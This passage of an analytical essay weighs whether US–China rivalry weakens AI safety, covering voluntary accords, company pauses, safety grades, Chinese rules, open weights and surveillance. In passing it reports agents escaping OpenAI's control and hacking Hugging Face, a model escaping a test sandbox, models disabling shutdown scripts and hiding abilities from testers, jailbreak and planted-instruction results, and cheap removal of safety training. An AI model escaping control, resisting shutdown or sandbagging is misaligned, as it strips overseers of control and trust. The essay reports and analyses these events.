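The next day Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promised to

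1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use,
2. give an internal team the power to check those controls,
3. work with an independent outside auditor, and
4. have a committee of its board oversee the results.

None of the four promises mentions China, and none is law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year.

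After the meeting, Amodei told reporters that "as the president has said, whoever wins AI wins", but also that the technology has "very real risks", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Days earlier, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold an AI dialogue, which was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). But on 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down calls for the two countries to work together on safety. Under his administration, rivalry seems to have been a bigger obstacle to joint safety work than to voluntary measures at home.

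Some proposals in Congress would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three that would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. One would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. None has become law, so they are evidence that some legislators are willing to regulate despite the race, but not that Congress as a whole is.

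The companies' own decisions are stronger evidence, because they delayed work on new models. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is almost a quarter of a six-month lead, but Anthropic's overall progress was set back by less than that, since it continued its smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

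These pauses may mean that China matters little to the companies' decisions about safety, or that it matters a good deal but the Chinese were far enough behind for the companies to pause, as the race models predict. The gap had widened again by that autumn, which fits the second explanation. A better test would come if a Chinese model caught up and American companies then had to decide whether to pause.

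On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. If only American companies kept to a limit, Chinese developers would reach it about six months later at the current lag. The American companies would have to persuade the Chinese to stop too, finish their safety work in time, or give up the limit.

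### Money, staff and time

Safety work appears to have grown, but more slowly than the AI industry. There is no complete account of safety investment because companies don't publish comparable figures. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety worldwide in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Annual private investment in American AI rose from $47 billion to $286 billion over the same period, so the number of safety workers per billion dollars invested fell from about eight to four. This ratio exaggerates the decline in effort, because much of the new money went into chips and buildings, and the estimate probably misses many people inside companies. CSET found that safety made up about 2% of AI research papers from 2017 to 2022, although the annual number of safety papers roughly quadrupled.

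OpenAI is the best-documented case of a company reducing its safety work. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune reported that the team never received it, and OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that about half the staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had left by August 2024. Several went to Anthropic, so the field lost fewer people than OpenAI did.

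Governments spend very little by comparison. The American AI Safety Institute began with about $10 million, while Britain gave its counterpart an initial £100 million. Britain may have found the money more easily because it isn't competing with China to build the most advanced AI, but it also has fewer large AI companies that might object.

### China or the company across town?

The timing suggests that competition among American companies, more than rivalry with China, led them to rush. No Chinese model had matched GPT-4 until May 2024, but American companies were already hurrying products out by then. Microsoft rushed out a chatbot in February 2023 that was soon threatening its users, and Microsoft's chief executive said he wanted to make Google "dance". In May 2024 OpenAI squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week, the Washington Post reported, and launched the model a day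 before Google's annual developer conference. The broken promise of computing power dates from the same period.

China's influence became easier to see in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model only weeks behind the American frontier. Altman called the new competitor invigorating and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is the most direct evidence that Chinese progress sped up an American developer, though a company can release a product earlier without testing it less. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. The newspaper attributed the cut to competition from Meta, Google and xAI.

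Companies' written safety policies fit the same pattern. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if another developer, wherever it was based, released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training models whenever it could not guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Time that such a commitment made little sense for one company while its competitors raced ahead. The competitor in either case could be Chinese, but both companies' closest competitors are American.

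Commercial competition and rivalry with China also reinforce each other. An American company that fears losing customers to another American company can tell Congress that regulation would help China, which is a more appealing argument than lost profits. That would make China important in political debates even if managers seldom thought about it when scheduling safety tests.

The effect of Chinese rivalry is hard to isolate because there is no American AI industry without a Chinese rival to compare against. The closest available comparisons suggest that regulation would have been weak anyway. Congress has failed for more than two decades to pass a general internet privacy law, and for most of that time China was rarely part of the debate. In Europe, whose developers trail those of both countries, the European Commission proposed in 2025 to delay parts of the EU's AI law by up to 16 months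 to help business. Companies' internal records would be better evidence, because they could show which competitors managers were worried about when they shortened a test or moved a launch date. In published accounts of such decisions, the competitors named are mostly American.

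## If China led in AI, would safety and freedom be worse served?

Chinese AI developers publish much less evidence of safety work than the leading American ones, and most of China's binding AI rules deal with content rather than catastrophic risks. A Chinese lead would therefore probably be worse for safety unless Chinese practice changed, as it has begun to do. The evidence that it would be worse for freedom is stronger, because researchers have measured censorship in Chinese models and the use of facial recognition against protest. This evidence doesn't settle how much risk the United States should accept to stay ahead.

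### What the safety grades measure

The best-known comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It grades companies on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. The three Chinese companies, Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87) and DeepSeek (0.47), all scored lower than four of the five American companies. The fifth, Elon Musk's xAI, scored 0.65. The French company Mistral came last.

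The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, using company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts, one based in Beijing, then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. They could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the questionnaire.

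The institute acknowledges that this method can't separate a company that tests its models privately from one that doesn't test them. Its results suggest that disclosure matters a great deal. The table converts the published letter grades back into points and averages them by country.

| Area | Five American companies | Three Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 |
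| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0 |

There is almost no gap for "current harms", which mostly covers how models score on safety benchmarks, how well their safeguards withstand attack, and what harm has come to light. The gap is widest where a company's grade depends on publishing something.

The near-tie probably makes the Chinese companies look better than they are. Users of American chatbots can sue, and reporters can investigate, so more American failures become public. Benchmarks of everyday behaviour also reveal little about severe dangers. The zero for risk assessment means the experts found almost nothing from the Chinese companies on whether their best models could help someone attack a power grid or make a weapon. None of the three had published a safety framework, a document that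 sets out which abilities would be too dangerous and what the company would do about them. Four American companies had weakened promises in theirs, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports, but outsiders could see the change and object.

Direct tests avoid the disclosure problem. In September 2025 CAISI tested models with a common "jailbreaking" technique, which disguises a forbidden request so that a model will answer it. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. CAISI has a political stake in such results, and DeepSeek has the lowest safety grade of the three Chinese companies, so the figures may not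 describe Chinese models in general. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, also tests frontier models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Headlines in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter list several changes that came too late for the summer grades: Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, Moonshot AI curbed the use of its Kimi models for hacking, and ByteDance set up a safety department.

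Outside safety assessment of AI is also growing in China, though much of it depends on companies' consent. ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, reports that CAICT, a government research academy, has invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments. China has also had a self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes since February 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

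### Political content and severe risks

China regulates chatbots more strictly than the United States does, but its rules mainly cover what chatbots tell the public. Under measures from 2023, a chatbot must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion. If a chatbot could influence public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

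In 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out how to test for this. A developer needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a third set, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics. The 31 risks also include discrimination, commercial offences and privacy violations. The standard was formally voluntary, but the Future of Life Institute says regulators use its successor to judge whether companies have obeyed the binding rules, with penalties that include fines and removal from app stores.

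These tests check a chatbot's answers, but the severe risks come mostly from a model's capabilities. The 2023 measures also apply only to services offered to the public in China, so a company can use a model internally, or publish its weights for foreigners, without passing the tests.

| Measure | Legal force | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | Political and other unlawful content |
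| Labelling rules (2025) | Binding | Unmarked AI-generated content |
| Rules on humanlike AI companions (2026) | Binding | Harm to users, especially minors |
| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Official policy | Agents that act improperly or escape control |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Voluntary | All AI risks, including loss of control |

In the summer of 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addressed the risks of frontier models. The United States had only state laws.

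China's official warnings about AI have become much more specific. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models in the second version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, alongside the party's usual focus on content. Version 3.0 (2026) describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers and broke into outside computer systems. It calls for AI to remain under human control at all times, but it also makes promoting innovation the first priority and counts foreign export controls among the security risks of AI.

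Regulators have moved fastest on agents. The May policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing agents' improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), and officials have begun drafting a mandatory safety standard. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a standards report that mainly covers practical failures, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also proposes limits on agents' autonomy.

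On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of AI systems, ifeng reported. This is weak evidence that a strict law is close, because a general AI law appeared in the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in the next one.

Later that month the party journal *Qiushi* published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports the view of Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk. But the essay doesn't call for slowing down. Some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. A year earlier, the think tank that tested coding models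 had ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

Some observers have long doubted that such documents mean much. Lao Mein (2023), in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, dismissed an early Chinese guideline as a list of feel-good statements and counted only one group in the country doing technical work on alignment. One reader with business experience in China replied that Chinese leaders take technical arguments seriously and can change policy very quickly once they decide to. Both had a point. The research field grew quickly, and Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier safety by early 2024, but the government still does not require developers to test for the dangers it describes.

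A leading China would also have to be willing to slow down. *China Daily* described the American AI leaders' calls for a slowdown in September 2026 as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA. If China were ahead, its government might hold back for the sake of safety, or it might fear losing its lead, as the US government does now.

### What changes if the leader publishes its weights

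Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's models for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. A company that finds a flaw in a closed model can fix it for every user at once or cut off access, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes releasing models in tiers, with developers opening a model only when they have credible evidence that they can control the risks.

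Openness also helps defenders. In July 2026, agents that had escaped from OpenAI's control broke into Hugging Face, which investigated the attack with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work, The Standard reports. TC260 warns that users can remove an open model's safeguards, but also that outsiders have trouble auditing a closed model.

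China's releases have so far been less dangerous than they might have been, because American models reached similar abilities first. If the lag is six months, software companies have about that long to use the stronger closed model to find and repair flaws in their products before anyone can download its equal. If a Chinese developer took the lead and kept publishing its best models, attackers and defenders would get new abilities on the same day. This may be the most important way a Chinese lead could affect safety, and it would matter even if Chinese developers were as careful as American ones in every other respect.

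Chinese companies might not keep publishing open models, though. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and points to the goodwill and foreign users that such models bring. But a company that is ahead gains less from these than one that is behind, because it could charge for its best model instead. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that Beijing may also regulate open models according to their risk. In August 2026, researchers said that Kimi K3 had escaped from a closed environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. Such an incident could persuade officials to regulate.

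### Censorship and surveillance

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. The ratio doesn't show how often either group repeated them, and an American government office decided which narratives were misleading. Academic work supports the general finding. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%.

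Political training may also affect how a model does ordinary tasks such as coding. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time, and 27% of the time when told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not show that anyone intended the increase.

Open weights weaken both censorship and safeguards because they let other people retrain the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions it had avoided, such as those about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Few people will retrain a model themselves, and users of DeepSeek's own chatbot can't, so this mostly helps companies and governments that run their own copies.

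Facial recognition provides the clearest evidence that AI can help an authoritarian government stay in power. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, matched 9,267 incidents of unrest in China with records of almost three million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition and cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area. The paper then used the weather to test whether the systems worked, since more people protest on fine days. Unrest rose less in fine weather in places that had already bought more of the technology.

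The companies that won facial-recognition contracts also benefited. They produced about 49% more software over the next two years than they had before, including products for private customers. Repression and innovation therefore supported each other, contrary to the hope that autocracies would stifle innovation and so fall behind in AI. One weakness of the study is that its data on unrest come from news reports. If a government with more cameras also got better at keeping protests out of the news, the study would overstate how many protests it prevented.

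A companion study by the same four economists, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), found 201 export deals for facial recognition by Chinese companies and 128 by American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, above all in years of domestic unrest. They showed no such preference for American AI or for other advanced Chinese technology. The purchases coincided with declines in the quality of the buyers' political institutions, but this doesn't prove that the cameras caused the declines, because a government planning a crackdown might buy cameras as part of it.

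### The argument over values

The objection to a future led by the Chinese Communist Party is that nobody outside the party can remove its leaders or publicly correct them. This isn't an objection to Chinese culture, much of which Taiwan shares. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave Taiwan 94 points out of 100 in 2025, compared with 84 for the United States and 9 for China. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and officials who will obey, and AI could do much of their work. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could preserve and enforce a set of values for an extremely long time, because an AI system can be copied exactly and could keep running without its values changing. Societies abandoned slavery partly because dissenters could argue against it,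 and a government that had locked in its values might never discover a comparable mistake of its own.

Rulers who no longer feared revolt might be gentler, as some people reply, but entrenched dictatorships have seldom relaxed control by choice, and people can't rely on freedoms that a ruler may withdraw at any time. A better reply is that leading in AI is very different from ruling the world. A six-month Chinese lead wouldn't let the party govern Americans or Indians, whose countries have nuclear weapons. The argument holds only if the lead is so large and lasting that nobody could resist China. Otherwise, the main losers would be people in China and in countries that bought its surveillance systems.

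Other critics think the comparison assumes too much about American institutions. America's Freedom House score was 94 in 2010 and fell ten points over the next 15 years. The National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls until Edward Snowden exposed the programme in 2013. Critics also cite the Pentagon's more recent punishment of Anthropic. An American president with obedient AI would have less need of officials who might refuse an illegal order. On this view, the comparison should consider American institutions as they will be when somebody builds such a system, and they may be weaker than today's.

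This objection shows that an American lead wouldn't guarantee freedom, but the two governments are not equivalent. Congress ended the phone-records programme in 2015, two years after Snowden disclosed it. Officials have told journalists what went wrong in the Minab school strike, and American states have passed AI laws against the president's wishes. Chinese counterparts to any of these are hard to find. The difference between the countries remains large, but it depends on courts, journalists and legislators, all of whom can lose their power.

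A third group thinks the danger is control by any single state. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a small group could use AI to seize power even in an established democracy, for example by building military systems that are secretly loyal to one person. If that happened in a country that already dominated the world, no foreign power could resist or offer refuge. If power were divided among several strong countries, they would at least limit one another.

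The danger of any monopoly is a good argument against aiming for an American one, but a balance of power also has drawbacks. It could prolong the race and the risk of war, and if both governments had total control at home, most of their people would be no freer. Monopolies can also all be dangerous without being equally bad, so someone who had to choose between an American and a Chinese one could still reasonably prefer the American one because the United States has elections.

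Even people who are sure that a Chinese-led future would be worse have to decide how much danger to accept to prevent it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American-led future is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth 0. Without a race, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and each country is equally likely to lead if the world avoids one. Racing raises the chance of catastrophe to 25%, but it also raises the American chance of leading, if the world avoids catastrophe, to 80%.

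| Value of a Chinese-led future | Expected value without a race | Expected value with a race |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 81 | 72 |
| 50 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| 20 | 54 | 63 |

In this example, racing makes sense only for someone who thinks a Chinese-led future would be less than half as good as an American-led one. The risk worth taking is larger for someone with a bleaker view of the Chinese Communist Party and smaller for someone with a bleaker view of American institutions. Better protection of American models against theft could preserve the lead without cuts to companies' safety work, so it appeals to both sides of this argument.
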